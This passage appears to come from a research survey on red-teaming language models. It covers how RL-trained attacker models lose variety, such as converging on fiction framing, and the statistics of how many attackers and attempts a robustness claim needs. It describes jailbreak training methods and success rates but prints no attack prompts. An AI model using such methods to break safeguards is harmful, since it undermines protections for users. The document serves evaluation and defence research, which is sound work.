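| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The gain from one adversary to the best group was 75% for Hopper, 13% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant.

The team then tried groups of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Robustness rose up to three adversaries and roughly declined after that. The total amount of training was the same for every group size, so this result does not establish that three is the right number. If the total is 3,300 practice runs, a single adversary gets all of them, three get 1,100 each and eleven get 300 each, while the robot always gets 3,300. Adversaries in larger groups are therefore less practised, and the robot may learn to exploit their mistakes. Vinitsky and colleagues expected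 this effect but did not show that it caused the decline. With ten times as much training, the peak might come at a larger group. Separating variety from strength would take a second experiment that gives each adversary the same amount of practice at every group size.

The objective also does not reward the adversaries for differing. For any one robot, they all solve the same problem, so n perfectly trained adversaries could all learn the same disturbance. The team relied on random starting points and noise in training to keep them different, and expected them to become identical if the robot had only one weakness. The team also did not settle whether groups help mainly through the best-of-n effect, in which a larger group is more likely to include one strong adversary, which has little to do with variety.

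### Groups of language models

An early attempt to do this with language models explicitly pushed the attackers to differ. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, blamed the lack of variety on training against a target that never changes. In their example of an attacker trained that way, 55% of attacks were requests about stealing and another 23% were requests about killing.

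In their game, attackers and targets hold multi-turn conversations, and each side starts with one model. In each cycle, a new attacker trains against the current mixture of targets, and a new target trains against the current mixture of attackers. Each joins its side, and a program then calculates how often each side should use each of its models so that neither could gain much by changing its mixture alone (an approximate Nash equilibrium).

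Each new attacker maximizes

payoff against the current targets + τ × f

where f adds up the distances in meaning between the outputs of all pairs of attackers, and τ sets how much difference counts. The proof that the process approaches an equilibrium requires τ to shrink towards zero. The proof therefore limits how much an opponent could gain against the final mixture, but it doesn't guarantee that the attackers stay different.

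Ma and colleagues report that their attackers found diverse and less direct attacks. Their models had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Their design also doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because larger groups always had more rounds of training.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, keep attackers apart by assigning them different work. They drew up a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play or slang, which gives 154 cells. Each attacker gets its own share of the styles. Its reward multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

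reward = P(reply is unsafe) × P(harm is of the assigned kind) × P(prompt is in the assigned style)

If all three numbers are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the attacker uses a familiar trick from another style and the last number drops to 0.1, the reward is 0.08, even though the attack works just as well. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it already produces most often.

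The main experiments used four attackers built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The two comparison methods, ordinary reinforcement learning and GFlowNets, each trained a single attacker. GFlowNets trains the attacker to write prompts in proportion to their reward, so that it does not write only the highest-reward prompt. The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled.

| Target | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GFlowNets | Four attackers with assigned styles |
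|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 74% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 80% | 98% |

A prompt that draws only a mild reply still fills a cell, so a filled cell is not necessarily a success. The paper's other measure, the QD-Score, adds up the highest harm score in each cell. Dividing it by the number of filled cells gives an average of 0.69 for the four attackers on Llama and 0.70 for GFlowNets. On Gemma the averages are 0.62 and 0.67, and on Qwen 0.86 and 0.82. The four attackers' advantage thus came almost entirely from filling more cells. Their prompts for Gemma 2 9B also transferred better than the other methods' prompts to five larger models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

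Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on Gemma. The QD-Score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight, while the share of filled cells stayed between 96% and 98%. They do not say whether the three groups made the same total number of attempts. In their training procedure, every attacker works at every step, so eight attackers would make four times as many attempts as two. Changing how often the program reassigned the styles moved the score by up to 6.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for going from two attackers to eight.

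In the test that comes closest to a fair comparison, run on three smaller targets, several attackers trained like GFlowNets, without assigned styles, did better than one. Wang and colleagues state that all methods had the same number of evaluations and training steps. This is evidence for using several attackers rather than one, but it doesn't show how the benefit grows with the size of the group. Neither of these language-model studies reports a comparison of several group sizes at a fixed total number of attempts.

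The grid limits this approach because it has only 11 styles, so a twelfth attacker would have no style of its own. People wrote the list of styles, and the group can cover that list thoroughly but isn't rewarded for finding styles outside it.

### How a reward for success narrows an attacker

Many recent attackers are trained with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same behaviour, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how it did compared with the rest of the group:

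advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 prompts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one prompt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a single lucky success. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Once an attacker has one method that always works on a behaviour, this reward therefore doesn't train it to find another.

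Training can also turn a small difference in success rate into a large difference in how often an attacker uses each method. Suppose an attacker uses methods A and B half the time each, and A succeeds on 60% of attempts and B on 50%. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies a method's share of attempts by e raised to its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of A's share to B's therefore grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, with each update. B's share falls from 50% to 8% after 24 updates, 0.8% after 48 and 0.07% after 72, even though B still works nearly as well as A.

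Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw something like this at Microsoft. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker and a target in turn. Training raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1 from 33% to 79.5% of HarmBench behaviours, with one message per behaviour. But the attacker came to present almost every request as material for a novel, changing little except the wording. (Its reward also scored how clear and faithful each prompt was, but included nothing for novelty.)

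When AdvGRPO trained a small Qwen model against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the model fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The success rate of a collection of human-written jailbreaks fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weaker result.

### Measuring the loss of variety

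In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) aimed to reproduce the effect and track it update by update. The attacker, Qwen2.5 14B, was rewarded only for success. The target, a small Microsoft model called Phi-4-mini, trained on the successful attacks after every two attacker updates.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours after every update. A text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, made it possible to calculate the distance between any two prompts. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the prompts for behaviour b after update u. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

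ADR(u) = [sum of d_b(u) over behaviours] / [sum of d_b(0) over behaviours]

An ADR of 1 means the attacker's prompts are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread has been lost. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, for an ADR of 0.60.

Tava made three runs from different random starting points, each with 24 attacker updates. A final check with fresh prompts gave these results:

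| Run | ADR early in training | Final ADR | Final ADR, comparing prompts of similar length | Behaviours broken on the first attempt, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful. In the first two runs, spread increased at first, and in Run 1 it stayed above its starting level for eight updates. A developer who measured only early training could have concluded that training makes attackers more varied.

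Some of the measured decline in variety occurs because the prompts grew longer during training and the encoder tends to place long texts closer together. Comparing prompts of similar length removes about a fifth of the decline. This correction is rough because most of the later prompts in two of the runs fell into a single group of long texts with no upper length limit. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing that variety had fallen clearly below 0.75 in every run, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are.

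ADR also does not measure how many methods an attacker uses. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same ADR, but fictional and hypothetical framings made up 79% of successful attacks by the end of Run 1 and only 32% by the end of Run 3, where three other families of attack made up 17% to 30% each. An attacker can keep several methods and still lose spread if it carries out each one more uniformly.

The attackers became less varied with training but broke more behaviours on the original target. Eight attempts broke 4 to 6 of the 26 behaviours before training and all 26 in every run afterwards. The narrower attacker was therefore much better for a tester interested only in that target and those behaviours. Its lack of variety would be a disadvantage against a target that resists its favoured method, but Tava did not test the trained attackers on other targets.

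### Narrowing against a frozen target

Ma and colleagues blamed the collapse on fixed targets. If they are right, a target that keeps learning should keep the attacker varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing a target that trained alongside the attacker with one that never changed. A third version kept the changing target but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the attacker.

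| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 | Attempts that succeeded after 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Target that trains too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Target that trains too, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker lost variety sooner against the frozen target, so Ma and colleagues were partly right. But the changing target delayed this loss of variety by only about six updates, and by the end the two attackers had almost equally low variety. The changing target took only about 12 small training steps each time, and a target that learned faster might have kept the attacker varied for longer.

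Halving the learning rate seems to have preserved variety mainly by slowing learning. At 12 updates, the attacker trained at the half rate had kept nearly all its variety but had learned little. When Tava compared the versions at points where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, ADR was 0.93 with the changing target, 0.75 with the half learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen target.

Tava also found that successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks overall were. From the first update onwards, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average across all attacks. The three runs of the earlier study showed the same pattern at all 72 updates. A new attack also succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded. Rewarding success would therefore push the attacker towards a narrower set of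 prompts from the start.

The end result resembles the example with methods A and B. Late in training against the changing target, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped using openings that still worked about half the time.

Each version in this study ran only once, so the differences between them are uncertain. The versions with the frozen and the changing target had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their ADRs differed by 0.16 after those updates. The gap of 0.395 at 12 updates is probably too large to be chance, since the four available runs with a changing target had ADRs between 0.70 and 0.89 at that stage. The gap of 0.03 at the end could easily be chance.

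Both studies also used one automated judge and one text encoder. If the judge too readily counted a certain kind of reply as harmful, the attacker could have learned to elicit that kind of reply instead of finding the target's weaknesses. A simpler measure, based on shared three-word phrases, showed no decline, but it started so close to its maximum that it was unlikely to detect one. Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing, so the evidence that the reward causes it is strong but indirect.

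### Attempts to keep an attacker varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to keep attacks varied. They trained three copies of the same attacker for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per behaviour. The first copy had no special treatment. For the second, they added a bonus to the reward when the attacker's word choice became too predictable. For the third, they used a method called OPEFO, which rebalances each update to keep predictability level.

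| Training | Attempts that succeeded | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus for unpredictable wording | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered attack success by ten points and increased variety slightly, mostly in surface details of the story around the request. When the team raised the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker's text became incoherent, because random words are the easiest way to be unpredictable. OPEFO stopped the wording from becoming more predictable and did not lower success, but the attacker kept using the same method. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that training has to reward variety in strategy, for instance by comparing each attack with the strategies used before.

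Wang and colleagues' assigned styles are a reward of that kind, which may be why they worked better. Another option is to vary the instructions. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker on 36,220 instructions. A larger model generated these by combining each goal with specific examples of it and different ways to disguise a request. The basic reward had three levels: no usable attack, a failed attack and a successful attack. Training made the attacker more effective even at goals that were not in its training data.

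But varied instructions don't guarantee varied attacks. In Tava's second study, the distance between attacks on different behaviours fell from 0.232 to between 0.124 and 0.178, depending on the version, because the attacker had come to use much the same pattern whatever the request. An attacker could also treat different instructions the same way, unless it is rewarded for following them as well as for succeeding.

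Keeping an attacker from the middle of training takes less compute. In Tava's version with the changing target, the attacker after 8 updates broke 92% of behaviours within eight attempts and had an ADR of 1.1. Four updates later it broke 96%, and its ADR had dropped below 0.9. For a test that allows several attempts per behaviour, the earlier attacker is almost as successful and clearly more varied. But developers are likely to watch success on the first attempt, and the later attacker would do better on that measure.

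### What copies of one attacker add

Identical copies of a trained attacker that work separately add attempts but not variety. The extra attempts can still help a lot, because the attacker may use a method in one of them that it rarely uses.

Suppose the earlier attacker, whose use of method B shrinks with training, now faces a target that always blocks method A but fails to block method B on 5% of attempts.

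| Training updates | Share of attempts that use method B | Chance that one copy succeeds in 100 attempts | Chance that ten copies succeed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 24 | 8% | 34% | 98% |
| 48 | 0.8% | 4% | 34% |
| 72 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 4% |

After 24 updates, the extra copies more than make up for the lost variety. But after 72 updates, even ten copies will almost certainly miss a weakness that a single untrained attacker would probably find. A developer who saw all 1,000 attempts fail might call the target robust, even though, on average, fewer than one of those attempts would have used the method that works.

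Copies of an attacker can add more than extra attempts if the developer makes them different, either by giving them separate styles, as Wang and colleagues did, or by letting each learn from its own conversations with the target. Training several attackers from different starting points should also help. Tava's three runs used the same settings but ended with different mixtures of methods. Each run broke all 26 behaviours, so it is unknown whether these differences would lead attackers to break different behaviours.

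To find out, a developer could use a harder list and compare the union coverage of ten separately trained attackers with that of one attacker given the same total number of attempts. The developer should repeat the comparison on a target that none of the attackers trained against, because a method they have all learned to favour may fail there for all ten.

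## How many attackers a robustness estimate needs

Suppose a developer hires 300 people to attack a model, and all of them fail. Whether 300 is enough depends on whether the developer wants to set an upper limit on the share of attackers who could break the model, set an upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds, or estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Each goal requires a different calculation, and a test large enough for one can be far too small for another.

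The calculations below assume a fixed target and judge, and attackers drawn at random from a stated population.

### When every attacker fails

Let q be the share of that population who would break the target under the conditions of the test. If n attackers work independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

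(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If none of n attackers succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate among similar attackers is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test with 300 attackers and no successes therefore can't rule out a success rate of 1%, or 1,000 successful attackers in a population of 100,000, though the true number may be zero.

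None of the 183 active attackers in Anthropic's invited bounty found a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 1.6%. Using all 405 people invited would lower the bound to 0.7%, but only by counting people who barely tried. The choice of denominator matters more in Anthropic's public demonstration, where one participant found a universal jailbreak. That is 0.3% of the 339 attackers Anthropic counted and 0.007% of the 13,960 users who tried the system. A developer worried about determined attackers should prefer a denominator close to 339. However, Anthropic counted only attackers who had succeeded on at least one question, so the 0.3% rate probably overstates how often determined people succeed.

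The bound rises with each success, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. To claim a rate below 1%, a developer therefore needs 299 attackers if none succeed, 473 if one does, or 628 if two do. The bound also rises if the judge misses successes. With a 23.6% miss rate, it is 1.3% for 300 attackers with no recorded successes.

The estimate also depends on what counts as part of the target. One report in the invited bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after a filter had flagged the answer. They did not count it, which is fair if the claim is only about the filters. If the claim is about the whole system, the report counts as one success among 183 attackers, and the bound would be 2.6%.

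### What a clean result is worth

A developer can judge how strongly to believe that the target is safe, which an upper bound doesn't show, by comparing how likely the test result is under two possible success rates. A run of 300 failures is 4.5 times as likely if 0.5% of attackers can succeed as if 1% can, but only 1.16 times as likely if 0.05% can as if 0.1% can. The test therefore provides decent evidence about a fairly common ability but almost none about a rare one.

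Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the sample size from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the developer starts with even odds between some failure rate and half that rate. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 independent trials if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur's trials are prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for attackers.

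A single successful attack can be evidence for a lower failure rate. In 520 trials, a failure rate of 1% should produce about five successes, so one success favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 7 to 1, and no successes favour it by about 14 to 1. When the two rates being compared are low enough, one success instead favours the higher rate, and is stronger evidence for it than no successes would be for the lower rate.

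Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes a larger sample. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Many release announcements make this kind of comparison, but the eight test suites Kaur examined contain at most 2,100 items.

The hardest claim to establish is that nobody will succeed. If 100,000 people attack the product after release, the chance that all of them fail is at least 95% only if q, each attacker's chance of success, is below about 1 in 2 million. By the rule of three, a test would need nearly 6 million attackers, all of whom fail, to show that q is that low. That is about 58 test attackers for each attacker expected after release.

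### Including a rare expert

The rule of three also shows how many people to recruit if only a few have the necessary skill. If experts make up a share e of the population, a random sample of n people includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

For experts who make up 1% of attackers, n is 299. For 0.1%, it is 2,995.

An expert may still fail in the time available, so the test should include more attackers. If each expert has a chance s of succeeding during the test, e × s replaces e in the formula.

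| Experts' share of attackers | Attackers needed to include one | Attackers needed if an expert succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

An expert's chance of success, s, can be well below a half. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one universal jailbreak of their single-filter system took 100 hours to find. If that is the average for an expert, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, an expert who spends 26 hours on the test (about the average in the invited bounty) has a 23% chance of finding a break. If 1% of attackers are experts, the test would then need about 1,300 attackers to have a 95% chance of finding one.

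A fixed budget of hours could go to many people working briefly or a few working longer, and the better choice isn't obvious. The next table divides about 4,700 hours, the estimated total for the invited bounty, among groups in which 1% are experts. The last column assumes that experts can't succeed in their first 20 hours, which they spend learning about the target.

| Group | Chance of a break if experts can succeed from the start | Chance of a break if they need 20 hours first |
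|---|---|---|
| 472 people, 10 hours each | 36% | 0% |
| 183 people, 26 hours each | 34% | 10% |
| 47 people, 100 hours each | 26% | 23% |

Giving many attackers a few hours each improves the estimate little if experts need no preparation, and makes it much worse if they do. The late successes in Anthropic's demonstration suggest that preparation matters, so once the group is reasonably large, a developer should probably give each attacker more time rather than add more attackers.

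Screening for experts can reduce the number of people needed for a test far more than either adjustment. If 59 randomly chosen experts all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such experts could succeed. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 likely attackers are experts and nobody else can succeed. Then at most five of the 100,000 could succeed, a bound that would take about 60,000 people to establish if they were chosen at random from all likely attackers. This reduction depends on knowing how common experts are and on recognising them. A screening test based on last year's attacks might select the wrong people.

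### Why more attempts do not replace more attackers

Reports of red-teaming often give the total number of attempts, which is n × m if n attackers make m attempts each. But attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, because that person brings the same skills and habits to each one.

Let v be the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same attacker. Attempts by different attackers are independent. The variance of the overall success rate adds up n × m variances and, for each attacker, m × (m − 1) covariances of size ρ × v:

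variance = [n × m × v + n × m × (m − 1) × ρ × v] / (n × m)² = (v / nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent attempts would have a variance of v divided by their number. The n × m attempts therefore give an average as precise as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 300 attackers make 100 attempts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same attacker is ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 2,750 independent attempts.

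| Correlation ρ | 300 attackers, 100 attempts each | 300 attackers, 1,000 attempts each | 3,000 attackers, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 27,300 | 27,500 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 2,970 | 15,800 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 600 | 5,450 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

However many attempts each attacker makes, the effective sample size can't exceed n/ρ, where n is the number of attackers and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the same attacker's attempts. With 300 attackers and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 3,000, and 100 attempts per attacker are enough to reach 92% of it. More attempts still help an attacker find a break, but they add little information about what other attackers would do.

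The production version of Anthropic's filters received about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues counted one high-risk vulnerability. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the rate would be about 24 vulnerabilities per million attempts. But if 100 people each made the same number of attempts and ρ were 0.1, the 198,000 attempts would give only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

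Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the zero-success bound, because the effective sample size formula describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a run of failures. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each attacker has a personal success rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For 300 attackers with 100 failures each and ρ = 0.1, this model gives an upper bound of 0.04% for the average success rate per attempt. Treating the attempts as independent gives 0.01%, which is much too low, and using the effective sample size gives 0.11%. A test with no successes contains no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it on a weaker target and hope that the estimate carries over.

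Estimates of correlation can be poor even when some attacks succeed. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) ran 277 usable tests that partly shared material and estimated a divisor of 2.9, but could not rule out a value as high as 7.5.

Some disclosures are unclear about which unit they count. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful results among 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per answer, even though users receive individual answers.

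Attackers' results can also be correlated. If 300 contestants belong to chat groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the contestants provide as much information as about 81 independent attackers. Copies of one trained attacker model count as a single attacker for this purpose, however many there are.

### A few campaigns or thousands of prompts

When an attacker learns from each reply, the attempts depend on one another, so Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

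This makes the sample look tiny, but one good campaign can be worth thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the target is unsafe change by a factor of

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A tester would need roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts to get about the same evidence when deciding between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

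A high success rate is not enough to make a campaign's failure informative, because failure must also be much less likely against unsafe targets than against acceptable ones. If a campaign broke 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure would multiply the odds that the target is unsafe by only 2/3. Five such failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the earlier campaign. These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The 90% would have to come from a positive control, a model that the developer knows to be unsafe and gives to the same attackers. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attackers succeed against them. Without that figure, a failed campaign may only show that the attackers were unskilled.

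### Failures that nobody has found

A developer who has found some failures may want to know how many remain. The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma ciphers.

The estimate uses the failures that have turned up exactly once. Imagine removing one observation at random from the record. If its failure appeared only once, the remaining record has never seen that failure. The share of observations that appeared once is therefore a good guess at the chance that the next observation will be new:

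chance that the next success is a new failure ≈ failures seen once / successes

If 10,000 attempts produced 200 successes, and 20 of those successes each exposed a model failure seen only once, about 10% of further successes should expose new failures. Dividing the 20 by all 10,000 attempts gives the chance that the next attempt will expose a new failure, 0.2%. *Optimal discovery* makes this second calculation separately for each of several experts to help decide whom to ask next. A red-team manager could use the same calculation to decide which attacker should get more time.

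The same idea works with attackers as the unit. In the earlier example of 100 attackers and 40 distinct failures, the estimate is that the next attacker will find 0.2 new failures, which equals the average number of new failures the hundredth attacker added.

Forecasting further ahead is much harder. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension that forecasts how many new items would appear in a further sample t times the size of the first. The unsmoothed version adds t times the number of items seen once, subtracts t² times the number seen twice, adds t³ times the number seen three times, and so on. For 200 more attackers in the example, t is 2. Ten of the failures were each found by 50 people, so the sum includes −10 × 2^50, and the forecast is about minus 11 quadrillion new failures.

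Li and colleagues avoid such results by shrinking the later terms, choosing among three settings for how much to shrink them. In the example, the mildest setting gives a forecast of 108 new failures and the strongest gives 42. The gap is wider because the example's counts are artificial, but a developer should still be wary of any forecast for several times as many attackers.

Researchers studying what language models know, rather than how they fail, repeatedly asked models to name theorems and diseases, then used the rarely named ones to estimate how many more the models knew. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189 in total.

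The one-step estimate is more reliable, though not with small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at worst about 0.61/n, where n is the number of successes. With 200 successes, an estimate of 10% would therefore have a typical error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much looser guarantee, which holds 95% of the time for any distribution and allows an error of 36 points with 200 observations and 5 points with 10,000. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a different estimate for samples of about ten, where the usual one can easily come out as 0% or 100%.

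None of this helps much with very rare failures. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. An estimate accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point may still not distinguish 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 2 million.

The estimate is more useful as a rule for when to stop looking. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses such a rule for categories of software flaw. The search can stop when fewer than 5% of observations belong to categories seen once and another estimator, Chao1, predicts less than one missing category. The red team with 200 successes does not meet the first requirement, so it should keep looking.

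### Comparing what two teams found

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of failures from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Since a 1992 study, researchers have also used it to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection.

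Suppose Team A finds 40 failures, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If the teams' discoveries are independent, Team B should also have found 30% of all the failures, so the total is 30/0.3:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different failures between them, so about 42 remain. A correction for small samples, Chapman's formula, gives a similar total:

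(41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

The 95% interval around it runs from about 65 to 129, which is wide for a test with two whole teams.

The bigger problem is that the teams may share blind spots. If another 100 failures require a skill that neither team has, the estimate stays the same, but the true total is 200. The estimate can be just as wrong even when the teams are able to find every failure. Suppose there are 50 easy failures and 150 hard ones. Team A finds 30 easy and 10 hard, and Team B finds 20 easy and 10 hard. If they work independently within each group, they will share about 12 easy failures and one hard one. The formula then gives about 95 instead of 200, because both teams are more likely to find the easy failures, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is.

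If teams divide the work between them, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will instead be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes such a case, in which a program searched mathematical papers for citations by label and by name. Authors need only one of the two, so the overlap was small and the estimated total too large. The estimate can also be too high if two teams describe the same jailbreak differently and nobody notices. For example, counting 12 shared failures as 6 would double the estimate to 200.

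Theodoro's tests show that an estimate can be far too low when its sources miss the same things. The tests estimated how many actions of AI agents were missing from incomplete logs, in runs of 316 to 353 actions where the true number missing was known. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. When those logs were combined with a record of the changes the agents had left behind, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. The faulty estimates gave no sign of the problem. For red-teaming, this suggests that paired teams should use different methods, as people and a trained attacker model do, in addition to working separately.

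Theodoro lists a few uses of these methods with language models. One was to estimate how complete a model's security audit of web applications was. Another was to count labelling errors using several models as judges, but the intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count. Neither was used to estimate how many ways there are to make a language model misbehave.

### Forecasting a much larger deployment

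The methods described so far either need successful attacks or treat all failures alike. A developer with access to the model can learn more from failed attacks by measuring how close each came to working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these measurements to forecast risk across far more queries than they test. SABER instead forecasts how attack success changes with more attempts at the same behaviours.

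Jones and colleagues first find each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the forbidden behaviour. They then convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs) predicts that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

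Because the line is straight, −log p for the best query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In a hypothetical test where the best of 10 queries works once in a million times and the best of 100 works once in 10,000, −log p shrinks by a third.

| Number of queries | Chance that the best one works |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 464 |
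| 10,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 100 queries once would almost certainly see only refusals, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that works one time in 15.

In the main experiment, a language model without safety training wrote queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the best query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Underestimates are worse for a developer than overestimates, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

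The team also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer if up to 500,000 queries were each sent once. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the team could calculate from the model without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best query would work more than half the time.

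One use of the forecast is to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on queries from a stronger attacker model or on 10 to 100 times as many from a weaker one. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. It was right in 79% of the settings where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. In one example, the weaker attacker was the better choice even though the stronger one improved faster with each extra query.

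An estimate that is off by a factor of ten or more is tolerable when the alternative is to see no successful attacks in testing and assume there will be none later. But Jones and colleagues tested only attackers that do not adapt, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. One model wrote all the queries for a given substance, so even 100,000 of them represent only one attacker.

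### What a larger sample cannot fix

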